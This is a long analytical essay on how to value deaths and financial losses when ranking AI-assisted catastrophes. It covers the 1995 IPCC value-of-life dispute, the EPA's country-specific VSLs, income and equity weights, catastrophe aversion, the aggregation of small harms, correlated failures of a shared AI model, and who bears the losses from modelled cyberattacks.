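Economists and governments fought over this choice in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second report. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, was a lead author of the chapter on climate damage. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the chapter's values ranged from $1.5 million per life in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones, a ratio of 15 to 1. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported the same ratio, but the campaigners' protest letter objected to a ratio of 10 to 1.

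Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, traced the damage estimates largely to Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, who both helped write the chapter. Fankhauser had valued a death in rich countries at $1.5 million, with a world average of $350,000, and Tol had used $3 million for rich countries. The chapter put total damage at 1.5% to 2% of world output in the year carbon dioxide reached double its pre-industrial level. According to Times Higher Education, this suggested that preventing the damage would cost more than the damage.

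At a meeting in Geneva in July 1995, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors. Delegations asked for a common value of life, preferably the higher one. The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, called the calculations "ludicrous".

Meyer and Cooper worked for the Global Commons Institute, the British group that led the campaign. They argued that willingness to pay is the wrong measure for a harm that others impose. Analysts should instead ask how much compensation the victims would accept, because that amount is not limited by their income. They valued every life at $1.5 million and put total damage in 2050 at 12% to 130% of world output. They also changed the assumed warming, the value of land and the list of damages, so we cannot tell from their total how much the value of life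 mattered.

Their point about compensation is a good one for large harms, but it does not establish that lives should be valued equally. For a risk of one in 10,000, the amount someone would pay to avoid the risk and the amount they would accept to bear it are both small relative to income, so in theory they should be close. Someone on $5,000 a year might also accept less money for the same risk than someone on $50,000, because each dollar does more for them. Meyer and Cooper had a stronger ethical argument. They held that a method is wrong if it prices lives differently by nationality. They thought the case for equal land values was weaker, but still objected that Fankhauser priced a hectare of Chinese wetland at a tenth of the price of a hectare in a rich country.

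David Pearce replied that the chapter only recorded how people value risks, which is affected by their incomes. If analysts valued everyone equally, he said, "We would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving." This is a fair warning to a poor country's government that uses a rich country's VSL. If eight in every 1,000 people die each year, preventing one in fifteen of those deaths at $10 million each would cost $5,333 per person a year, which is more than the average income in the poorer country above. But an estimate of climate damage measures harm and does not require the victims to pay to prevent it.

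Governments compromised in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, writing that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. They added that using a single value at the world average could leave total damage unchanged while greatly increasing developing countries' share, and that a single value at the rich-country level would multiply the total several times. *How much is a life worth?*, a later Global Dashboard blog post, says the economists redid their analysis. That is probably wrong, since David Pearce said in August 1995 that the chapter was complete and could not be changed, and the summary still describes research that valued lives unequally.

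The IPCC returned to the question in its next report, in 2001. According to its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the 2001 report recommended that studies which price lives use weights based on average world income, to treat all human beings as equal.

### How the US government valued deaths abroad

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless chose values that vary by country in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). Each expected death in the United States counts for $10.05 million in 2020 dollars. For other countries, the EPA assumed that people would pay the same share of their income as Americans to reduce a given risk. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa was one eighteenth of the US figure in 2014, and at that ratio a death there counts for about $560,000. The choice matters because deaths from heat and cold are the largest category of damage in the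 two models that estimate them separately.

The EPA's main reason was consistency with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which values each effect at what the affected people would pay. The agency stressed that its figures describe how people trade their own money against risk, not what it thinks their lives are worth. In 2011 its science advisers had given the practical reason that using a value higher than a group would pay can lead to decisions that leave the group worse off.

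The government of a poor country could easily make that mistake. At a VSL of $560,000, people with an average income of $2,841 would pay about $56 each to cut their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. A government that used the US VSL would be willing to charge them $1,005, or 35% of their income, for the same protection. They might have spent that money on food or medicine, which also save lives.

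*Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2023) supports the EPA for a similar reason. It argues that lower values don't devalue foreign lives, because a country's income affects what it chooses to spend money on.

The argument is much weaker when someone else pays. If Americans bear the cost of a US rule on emissions, using a high VSL for Kenyans doesn't make them buy safety they do not want. A defender of the EPA could say that Kenyans might still prefer cash. If the rule costs $5 million for each Kenyan life saved, the people it protects would probably rather divide $1 million among themselves. But as with Harberger's objection to income weights, this matters only if somebody will send the money.

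The EPA bases VSLs on income when it values deaths in different countries, but within the United States it uses one average VSL for rich and poor. *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Shimberg 2023), an undergraduate thesis at Yale, extends the domestic practice to the world by using a global average. Its preferred estimate is $380 per tonne, twice the EPA's $190, but it also uses a different estimate of how many people climate change will kill. In a cleaner comparison cited by the EPA, Tamma Carleton and colleagues put the damage from deaths at $15 to $65 per tonne with VSLs based on income and at $46 to $144 with a global average. Using the global average doubled or tripled the result, presumably because a disproportionate share of the deaths occur in poorer countries.

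Most country-specific values for poor countries are rich-country values that an analyst has scaled down with an assumption about income, because few local studies exist. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched for studies of VSL in the 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 studies, several with serious limitations.

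### When income weights make deaths equal

Income weights work in the opposite direction, because they raise the value of each dollar a poor person would pay. Let V be the VSL of someone at the reference income r. If the VSL rises by ε% (epsilon) when income rises by 1%, someone with income y has

VSL = V × (y / r)^ε

The income weight for the same person is (y / r)^(−η). Multiplying the two gives the weighted value of that person's death:

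V × (y / r)^ε × (y / r)^(−η) = V × (y / r)^(ε − η)

If ε and η are equal, the exponent is zero and every death counts as V, whatever the victim's income. A poor person's death counts for more than a rich person's if η is larger than ε, and for less if η is smaller. Without income weights, η is zero and nothing offsets the effect of income on the VSL.

Christian Azar and Thomas Sterner applied equity weights to climate damage in 1996. According to Anthoff and Emmerling, a 1997 paper by Fankhauser, Tol and David Pearce, whose work had caused the dispute in 1995, proposed converting weighted damage back into money using the value of a dollar to someone with average world consumption. That makes average world income the reference, so when ε = η each death is valued at the VSL of someone with that income.

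The table gives the weighted value of a death at one eighteenth of the reference income, where a death at the reference income counts as 1.

| η | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no income weights) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 57 | 18 | 4.2 |

The EPA's choice of ε = 1 has reasonable support. Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 that ε is between 0.5 and 0.7 in the United States and slightly above 1 in other countries. The 2019 Gates Foundation-funded guidelines for global health projects include a calculation with ε = 1.5 for poorer countries.

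The lowest and highest values of ε look less plausible for comparing very rich and very poor countries. Scaling the US VSL down with ε = 0.6 gives about $1.8 million for sub-Saharan Africa. The average person there would give up 6% of a year's income to cut the risk of death by one in 10,000, three times the share an American would. With ε = 1.5, the VSL is about $130,000, or 46 years of income, not much more than a young adult might expect to earn in a lifetime. But with so few studies in poor countries, nobody can rule out a value such as 1.2. If ε is 1.2 and η is 1, a death at one eighteenth of the reference income would count for 0.56 instead of 1.

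The formula also shows that a uniform VSL gives deaths the same values as income weights with η = ε. Following work by Danny Bressler and Geoffrey Heal, Shimberg proves a version of this for the social cost of carbon: a uniform VSL treats deaths as equity weighting does, but all other damage as the Kaldor-Hicks test does. A poor person's death then counts as much as a rich person's, but damage to a poor person's home still counts at the market price. To be consistent, an analyst would weight property damage too.

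For consistency, the uniform VSL should also be based on the same reference income that the analyst uses to weight property losses. If the reference is US income, the VSL is about $10 million. If it is average world income, the VSL is the value at that income. Using US income to weight property but a world-average VSL for deaths would give deaths too little weight relative to property damage. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* provides base values for the United States, country income groups and the world, so an analyst can match the VSL to the reference income.

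### What a death costs in well-being

In 2014, Matthew Adler, James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich compared the value of a statistical life (VSL) with social welfare functions, which rank outcomes by how well off everyone is. Shimberg, following Adler, explains that essentially two kinds of function meet a few plausible conditions, such as that everyone's interests count equally and that an outcome is better if it helps somebody and harms nobody. A utilitarian function adds up well-being, while a prioritarian one gives extra weight to the well-being of people who are badly off.

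In the standard theory, the VSL is the well-being someone would lose by dying divided by the value of an extra dollar to them. If u(y) is the well-being of a person with income y, and being dead counts as zero, then

VSL = u(y) / u′(y)

Here u′(y) is the value of one more dollar. A rich person's VSL is high partly because they have more well-being to lose and partly because a dollar means less to them. An income weight multiplies the VSL by u′(y), which removes the second effect but not the first.

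Suppose η = 1 and life on $500 a year is no better than being dead, so that u(y) = ln(y / 500). Someone on $50,000 then has a well-being of 4.6, and someone on $5,000 has 2.3. The richer person's VSL is 20 times the poorer person's. The income weights remove a factor of 10, so the poorer person's death still counts half as much as the richer person's. A utilitarian who reasons this way will always count the poorer person's death for less, however large η is.

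The theory implies that, in the earlier formula, ε is always larger than η. Louis Kaplow pointed out in 2005 that this conflicts with the evidence, since estimates of ε are often around 1 or lower while many estimates of η are higher. People's choices about risk may not fit the theory, or people may have different utility functions. Analysts who choose η = 1.4 may also be expressing a moral priority for the poor as well as a belief about how much a dollar benefits them.

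Adler, Hammitt and Treich showed that social welfare functions can rank safety measures differently from the VSL. A prioritarian function can count a poor person's death for more than a rich person's. Whether it does depends on how strong the priority is, and on whether the analyst applies it to people's prospects before a disaster or to their outcomes afterwards. Neither approach guarantees that all deaths count the same. The belief that they should, which the delegations in Geneva held, rests on a separate moral principle. Analysts can adopt that principle directly instead of looking for values of ε and η that happen to cancel.

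### Ranking threats and spending public money

Counting deaths applies that principle directly. It requires no data on the victims' incomes and no estimate of ε or η, so people who disagree about these can still use the result. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries works the same way. But a simple count treats the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old alike, and it gives 1,000 deaths in one disaster the same weight as 1,000 spread over many years. It also cannot show whether a pandemic is worse than a financial crash.

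A count of deaths by country is the best starting point for a model that ranks AI threats. The ranking is meant to show where people are in most danger, which has little to do with what they could afford to pay for protection. If the model used each country's own VSL, an engineered pandemic that killed 9,000 people in the poorer of the two countries above would rank below one that killed 1,000 in the richer country. If the modeller needs a single scale for deaths and property, it is better to use one VSL for everyone and weight property losses by income, with the same reference income for deaths and property. The modeller should also test other levels of the VSL, since a higher one moves every deadly scenario up relative to those that cause only financial losses.

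A government that spends its citizens' money to protect them has good reason to use its own national VSL. If a poor country's health ministry used the US figure, it could spend its whole budget on a few expensive precautions against AI-assisted attacks and have nothing left for vaccines. Within the country, a single average VSL is easier to defend than separate values for rich and poor, because taxpayers share the cost and the government owes every citizen protection.

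Such a government will find it harder to value deaths abroad. If it gives foreigners standing and is willing to pay them cash, their own VSL helps show whether they would prefer the money to the protection. If it will not pay them and its own AI developers create the risk, a uniform value is fairer, because a lower VSL for poorer victims mainly reduces what those developers must spend on safety.

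An international fund with a fixed budget for saving lives may not need a VSL. If it could prevent a death for $200,000 in one country and for $2 million in another, $10 million would save 50 people in the first or five in the second.

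## Whether concentrated losses are worse than spread-out ones

Death counts and unweighted dollar totals don't measure concentration, the degree to which a loss falls on few people or countries. Standard economic theory implies that a financial loss is worse when it is concentrated, and gives a way to calculate how much worse. For deaths, there are conflicting intuitions and conflicting theories about whether concentration makes a loss worse.

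### The share of income each victim loses

Suppose three AI-assisted frauds each take $1 billion from people who earn $10,000 a year. The first takes $100 from each of 10 million people, the second takes $5,000 from each of 200,000, and the third takes $8,000 from each of 125,000. All the victims have the same income and therefore the same income weight, so the three weighted losses are equal.

The utility function behind the weights gives a different answer. Someone whose income falls from c to c − L loses u(c) − u(c − L) in well-being. Dividing by c^(−η), the value of a dollar at the original income, converts this into dollars lost in small amounts. If s is the share of income lost, each dollar taken then counts as

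−ln(1 − s) / s dollars at η = 1, or 1 / (1 − s) dollars at η = 2

| Loss per person | Share of income | Victims | Well-being loss, η = 1 | Well-being loss, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 10 million | $1.01 billion | $1.01 billion |
| $5,000 | 50% | 200,000 | $1.39 billion | $2 billion |
| $8,000 | 80% | 125,000 | $2.01 billion | $5 billion |

For the same total loss, at η = 1, taking $5,000 from each person affected is about 1.4 times as bad as taking $100 from each, and taking $8,000 from each is twice as bad. At η = 2, they are about twice and five times as bad, respectively.

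Income weights miss this because they value every dollar at the victim's original income. By the time someone is down to $2,000, the next dollar is worth five times as much at η = 1 and 25 times as much at η = 2. At η = 1, the error is only about 5% for someone who loses a tenth of their income. At 80% it is as large as the effect of halving the victim's income, so a model that carefully weights by income but ignores the size of each loss could easily rank two frauds the wrong way round. (The formulas assume that victims cut their spending by the full loss in one year. Savings or loans would soften the blow, which is part of coping capacity.)

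A more general measure comes from the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson, who developed it in 1968 and 1970. The equally distributed equivalent of a set of incomes is the single income that would be just as good if everyone had it:

e = u⁻¹[(u(c₁) + u(c₂) + … + u(cₙ)) / n]

Here u⁻¹ converts average well-being back into an income. If the 10 million people in the example are the whole population, each fraud lowers average income from $10,000 to $9,900. At η = 1, the equally distributed equivalent also falls to $9,900 if everyone loses $100, but it falls to $9,862 if 200,000 people lose $5,000 each and to $9,801 if 125,000 people lose $8,000 each. At η = 2, it falls to $9,524 in the $8,000 case.

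The World Bank's well-being loss is based on the same idea. Both it and the equally distributed equivalent already take account of low incomes as well as large losses.

### One expected death, arranged four ways

Every death takes a whole life, so the reasoning about shares of income does not apply. But deaths can still occur in one event or across many. Austria observed two days of national mourning after a train fire at Kaprun killed 155 people. Few people would call the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010 a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson asks whether 155 deaths in one accident are really worse than 155 deaths in a hundred accidents.

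Stefánsson also has a smaller example with two people, Ann and Bob, who are the only doctors in a remote village. In each of these arrangements, the expected number of deaths is one:

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known victim | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lottery for one victim | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
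| Shared fate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Catastrophe aversion means preferring less spread in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same. Ralph Keeney defined it in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) for simple risks. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, although the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, extend the definition to any two risks with the same expected deaths, where the one with the wider spread is more catastrophic.

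Keeney proved that catastrophe aversion conflicts with wanting people to face equal risks. Suppose Ann's risk of dying is p, Bob's is 1 − p, and the two risks are independent. The chance that both die is p × (1 − p), and so is the chance that neither dies. Each of these chances is zero if Ann's risk is 100%, 16% if it is 80%, and 25% if it is 50%. Making the risks more equal therefore makes it more likely that both die and more likely that neither does, while the average stays at one death.

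The proof depends on people's risks being independent. In the lottery for one victim, Ann and Bob face equal risks, but the number of deaths doesn't vary because Bob survives exactly when Ann dies. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients could create this situation. In disasters, people more often die or survive together. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extended Keeney's analysis to dependent risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) and worked out when more equal and more correlated risks make a situation more catastrophic.

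### Fair chances and fair outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin for a prize is better than handing it to one of two people. The same reasoning favours the lottery for one victim over the known victim. One doctor dies either way, but the lottery gives Ann a chance of surviving. Someone who cares only about fair chances will be indifferent between the lottery, separate risks and shared fate, since Ann and Bob each face a 50% risk in all three.

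Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects to judging risks by people's chances alone. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than without climate change. But if everyone's chance of gaining makes up for their chance of losing, someone who looks only at chances must call climate change harmless, even though they know they will regret that judgment whatever happens.

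Fleurbaey instead works out the equally distributed equivalent of people's well-being in each possible outcome, then averages across outcomes. *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (Adler 2025) illustrates this with two people who each have an even chance of a well-being of 25 or 81. If both always get the same level, the equivalent is either 25 or 81, for an average of 53. If one gets 25 and the other 81, an evaluator who gives priority to the worse-off by taking square roots averages 5 and 9 to get 7, so the equivalent is 7² = 49. The first case scores higher, although each person's own prospects are the same in both.

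The main views rank the doctors' risks as follows:

| View | Known victim | Lottery for one victim | Separate risks | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only expected deaths matter | Tied | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Fair chances | Worst | Tied for best | Tied for best | Tied for best |
| Fair outcomes (Fleurbaey) | Tied for worst | Tied for worst | Middle | Best |
| Catastrophe aversion | Tied for best | Tied for best | Middle | Worst |

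Fleurbaey calls the appeal of avoiding catastrophes an illusion. Fleurbaey argues that people find it attractive because they imagine a disaster would also endanger later generations, and that an analyst should count those generations directly. Fleurbaey adds that shared fate has the lowest chance of killing at least one person. For the two doctors, that chance is 50%, compared with 75% for separate risks and 100% for the lottery.

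Much of the disagreement comes from how deaths affect other people. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that all of them live and hardly any chance that some are left to mourn the others. Flying together is worse for a village's only two doctors, because if both die, nobody is left to treat the sick. For a similar reason, the US president and vice president do not travel together. An analyst could count grief, untreated patients and a leaderless government as further losses without treating deaths as better or worse because they happen together.

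Fleurbaey's ranking is hard to accept in extreme cases. Rheinberger and Treich point out that outcomes are most equal when everyone dies or nobody does. In a world of 8 billion people, Fleurbaey's measure would rank a one-in-8-billion chance of human extinction as better than one certain death. Fleurbaey could reply that extinction also harms future generations, so the expected losses are not equal. That seems right, but it requires giving standing to people who would never exist, which is controversial.

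Adler also objects that the measure can make a decision depend on people it does not affect. In one example, two policies change the well-being of Charles and Deb but do not affect Ernie. Under Fleurbaey's method, one policy is better if Ernie is well off and the other is better if he is badly off. An adviser who knew the outcome would never change their recommendation because of Ernie. Adler therefore prefers methods that score each person separately and add up the scores, which rank all four arrangements equally. Fleurbaey accepts that it is awkward for a decision about the future to depend on how well off past generations were, but thinks it reasonable to worry about people ending up worse off than their ancestors.

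### What surveys and safety rules support

Most survey evidence goes against catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich review 19 results from studies in which people made choices about risks to others' lives. In 13 of them people preferred the option with the wider range of possible death tolls, in three they preferred the narrower range, and three were mixed. In a study of 222 people about the London Underground, 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In another study, on road accidents, participants explained that planners should answer for repeated small accidents, whereas a rare large one was more like bad luck.

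Some of these results probably have more to do with fairness than with catastrophes. In one, 53 people had to share out a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, or cut the risk to 5% for half the island and leave the other half at 15%. All but one chose equal risks. That choice raises the standard deviation of the number of deaths only from 2.96 to 3, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The result is therefore good evidence that people like equal chances, but very weak evidence that they accept catastrophes.

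Wording also affects people's choices. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that 78% of people preferred a gamble to a certain result when they described a disease programme in terms of deaths, but 72% preferred the certain result when they described the same choice in terms of lives saved. An early survey, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), found that most people preferred one certain but anonymous death to a 1% risk for each of 100 people. In a later attempt to replicate it, 42 of 53 people chose the 1% risk.

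All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they give little guidance on an engineered pandemic that could kill millions. People also tend to feel less about each additional death as the numbers grow, which may explain why they accept large accidents but does not justify it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. That is plausible, since 200 million is over half the US population and society might not function after such a loss.

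Safety rules in several European countries limit how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people may happen, and these limits can be stricter about large accidents. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years. A regulator neutral about catastrophes would then tolerate one with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years, while a catastrophe-averse regulator might tolerate it only once in 100,000 years. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits have little basis in theory, and the surveys don't provide one.

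### Whether small losses can outweigh a death

In the money example, at η = 1, 125,000 people losing $8,000 each is about as bad as 20 million people losing $100 each. A VSL extends this comparison to deaths. If the VSL is $2 million for people who earn $10,000, then stealing $100 from each of 10 million people is about as bad as killing 500 of them. Many people would say that no number of $100 thefts is as bad as even one death.

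Philosophers disagree about whether to add up losses in this way. Kelleher (2014) writes in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* that most consequentialists think enough small benefits can outweigh any large one, and most non-consequentialists do not. Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, describes a case that makes consequentialists uneasy. A vast number of people will have a minor headache for another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. A consequentialist has to compare the two outcomes, and so cannot rule out the killing in advance.

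The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a middle position in 1998, and Voorhoeve (2015) gives a version of it in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*. In one example, a health manager can either save one young adult from death or prevent some number of other people from becoming paraplegic. Voorhoeve thinks the manager should prevent the paraplegias if there are enough of them, but should save the life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache for a day.

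Voorhoeve decides which harms count against a death by asking which ones people may spare themselves instead of saving a stranger's life. Someone who can afford only one treatment may prevent their own paraplegia rather than save the stranger, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. So only the paraplegia counts against a death. The manager then adds up the claims that count, giving more weight to people who have more at stake or who would otherwise be worse off.

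In an online survey of 532 people, 64% gave the same pair of answers as Voorhoeve. Another 31% would save the life whatever the number of paraplegias, and only 4% thought that enough headaches and enough paraplegias could each outweigh it. Voorhoeve warns that the sample, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, is not representative.

*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) explains a good utilitarian reply from Derek Parfit. Suppose we would always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of people an extra minute each. In a population of a million, we could make that choice a million times, favouring a different person each time. Everyone would gain a year but give up a million minutes, or about 1.9 years, so a rule that seemed to protect each individual would leave them all worse off.

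Utilitarians can also appeal to everyday risks. If five million people each took a one-in-a-million risk of death to get rid of a headache, about five would die, yet few of us would stop them. It seems odd to allow five deaths to relieve those headaches but never to allow one. The usual answer is that these people take the risk for their own benefit, whereas Norcross's innocent person gets nothing in return.

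Parfit's argument is convincing for policies that governments repeat, such as health spending or road safety, but less so for a single catastrophe. A person who dies in the catastrophe cannot gain the extra minutes from later decisions, and the people who lose $100 may never be in danger themselves. But a rule for AI safety would apply to many decisions over many years, so Parfit's argument is more relevant to it than it first appears.

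Voorhoeve's rule would also be difficult to build into a catastrophe model. Under the rule, a $100 theft counts against other thefts but not against deaths, so no fixed weight could represent it in a total. Voorhoeve applies the rule only to natural harms whose outcomes are certain, so using it for AI risks would be an extension. A modeller could still make the rule usable by publishing the number of deaths and the number of people who lose, for example, less than 1% of their income, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and more than 50%. Readers who think small losses cannot outweigh deaths could then leave the small losses out.

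### Losses too large for one country

The Kaprun fire was a catastrophe for Austria, or at least for Salzburg, but not for the world. The same can be true of much larger losses. A loss of $10 billion is 0.01% of a year's output in a world economy of $100 trillion, but 80% for a country that produces $12.5 billion a year.

A loss of that size can destroy the means of recovering from it. Rheinberger and Treich note that an extreme event can damage courts and insurers, which people would normally rely on afterwards. A government that has lost most of its tax base may also be unable to pay police, nurses and engineers. Suppose five countries each produce $12.5 billion a year and can each absorb a loss of up to 20% of that, or $2.5 billion, but every dollar lost beyond that limit causes another dollar of damage as services break down. If each country loses $2 billion, the total loss is $10 billion.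 If one country loses the whole $10 billion, it exceeds its limit by $7.5 billion and the total rises to $17.5 billion.

The extra $7.5 billion is ordinary damage, calculated without equity weights, so it belongs in the unweighted total as well. Catastrophe models that count only the initial damage will omit it, and they will omit the most in small countries.

However, a country hit alone can get help. Other governments can send money, doctors and engineers if they have not suffered the same disaster, but nobody is left to help if every country is crippled at once. Borders are also only a rough guide to who can recover. A city in a large country might lose 80% of its output, just as the small country did, but it has a national government behind it. An analyst should therefore check whether an institution that can organise the recovery survives, instead of giving a country extra weight simply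 because it is small.

### When everyone relies on the same AI model

If many organisations use the same AI model, they are likely to fail at the same time. A flaw in the model is present everywhere it runs, an attacker who finds a way past its safeguards can use the same method against every customer, and a bad update can reach all of them on the same day. Buying from several developers may help less than it seems to, since different models can share training data, methods or cloud providers.

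Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to set drug doses, and each has a 1% chance per year of a fault that kills 10 patients. Expected deaths are 10 a year, whether or not the faults are independent.

| | Separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of 50 or more deaths in a year | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 deaths in a year | Practically zero | 1% |

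People who care only about expected deaths, or only about fair chances, have no reason to prefer either arrangement, since each patient's risk is the same under both. Someone who is averse to catastrophes will choose the separate systems. Fleurbaey's measure favours the shared model, though only slightly if the 1,000 patients are a small part of the population.

On the standard view, correlated financial losses are worse because the same person can bear several at once. Suppose a household earning $10,000 uses two services, and the failure of either would cost it $4,000. If they fail in different years and the household recovers in between, it loses 40% of its income twice. If they fail together, it loses 80% at once. The total loss is $8,000 either way, but the joint failure does 1.6 times as much harm at η = 1 and three times as much at η = 2. Correlation can also matter under Voorhoeve's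 rule. A $100 loss may be too small to count against a death, but fifty such losses in the same week would take half the household's income.

The hospital example assumes that each fault kills 10 patients no matter how many hospitals fail. In practice, a hospital whose system fails can transfer patients to a neighbour, but not if the neighbour's system has failed too. Deaths per failed hospital would therefore rise with the number of failures, and even someone who cares only about expected deaths would have a reason to avoid the shared model. Countries face the same problem. A government that ran its hospitals, payments and tax collection on one model could lose all three at once, and its neighbours could not send much help if they depended on the same model.

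Variety can increase expected deaths, though, if the alternatives are less reliable. If using separate systems raised each hospital's chance of a fault from 1% to 1.5%, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 15 a year before counting any benefit from transfers. Someone who still preferred the separate systems purely out of catastrophe aversion would accept five extra expected deaths a year to avoid a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths.

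## Who would bear the losses in different AI catastrophes

A fault in a widely shared AI model harms the people who depend on it, who are probably richer on average than the victims of a drought or a heatwave. Income weights change a comparison between catastrophes only when the catastrophes hit different income groups. If every AI catastrophe hit the same mix of rich and poor people, the weights would multiply all the losses by the same number and leave their ranking unchanged.

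### The average weight of the victims

If person i loses Lᵢ dollars and has an income weight of wᵢ, then

weighted total / unweighted total = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ Lᵢ

This ratio is the average weight of the victims, with each victim counted in proportion to their share of the loss. In the made-up attack on a payment network, groups with weights of 0.5, 1, 4 and 16 bore 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the loss, so the average weight is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.9. The poorest group's 10% of the loss makes up more than half of the weighted total.

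Suppose catastrophe A costs five times as many dollars as catastrophe B. Weighting makes B the larger loss only if the average weight on B's losses is more than five times the average weight on A's. With US incomes as the reference, the average weight in Prest and colleagues' climate estimate was nearly eight. Losses from an attack that hit typical Americans would have an average weight of about one.

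A loss is regressive if it takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. An average weight above one doesn't prove that a loss is regressive, because the weight may be high only because the reference person is rich. An analyst can test for regressivity by setting η at 1 and using the average income of the whole population as the reference. The average weight is then exactly one if everyone loses the same share of income, higher if poorer people tend to lose larger shares, and lower if richer people do. The people in the payment attack had an average income of about $18,000, and using that as the reference gives an average weight of 1.3. The attack was mildly regressive, since it took 4% to 5% of income from the two poorer groups and 2.5% from the two richer ones.

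### Attacks on software and infrastructure

SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks each assume a type of victim. Murray and colleagues chose these:

| Attack | Assumed victim |
|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks |
| Data theft and extortion | Healthcare providers, schools, law firms, regional banks |
| Stealing passwords to sell | Firms with 50 to 250 employees |
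| Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies |
| Ransomware, smaller target | Firms with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million |
| Ransomware, larger target | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Sabotage, smaller target | A regional US electricity utility with about 500,000 customers |
| Sabotage, larger target | A US utility with 7 to 9 million customers |
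| Espionage | A large aerospace and weapons contractor |

These are assumptions about typical targets rather than a count of real victims. The modellers started from US and UK government lists of critical infrastructure and favoured attacks that had been common. The smaller ransomware victim takes in roughly $130,000 to $200,000 per employee, which would be ordinary in a rich country but exceptional in a poor one. Most of the nine scenarios would therefore probably have an average weight near one if US incomes are the reference.

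The people an attack harms may be poorer than the organisation it targets. One precedent for the data-theft scenario is the breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, after which the hacker blackmailed patients. In the larger sabotage scenario, about a million customers lose power. If coping costs every household a similar amount, the outage takes a larger share of income from poorer households within the United States, even though nearly all the victims are rich by world standards.

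Real attacks also reach more countries than the scenarios do. US agencies reported in 2025 that Ghost, a ransomware group that Murray and colleagues cite as a precedent, had compromised victims in more than 70 countries.

There is little good data on losses by country. *RCVaR* (2023), a cost model built from industry reports, finds that cyberattacks cost companies far more than the global average in a few countries and relatively little in most. It suggests that companies in the high-cost countries may suffer more attacks, pay more to deal with them, or attract more sophisticated attackers such as foreign states. The source reports keep companies anonymous, so analysts can't separate the effect of a company's country from the effects of its size and industry.

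Hardly any losses from sabotage have been priced. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) analyses Advisen's commercial database, which for 2008 to 2020 has more than 1,900 priced losses from one kind of privacy violation but only six from incidents involving industrial controls. Six incidents can't show how the harm from a disabled power grid varies with income, so estimates have to rely on scenarios.

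Poorer countries have weaker defences. Developing economies have more than 80% of the world's people but only 12% of its secure internet servers and 5% of its high-performance computing capacity, according to World Bank figures reported in China Daily's *AI impacts on developing nations gauged* (2026). Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund, writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries.

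These figures don't clearly show who would lose more. A country with few servers probably has few people who can repair them, but it also has fewer services for an attacker to shut down. Almost a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack stable electricity, so an attack on the grid would interrupt less there than in Ohio. Recorded dollar losses from cyberattacks seem to fall mainly on richer countries, but nobody knows whether poorer countries lose a larger share of their income.

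### Engineered pathogens

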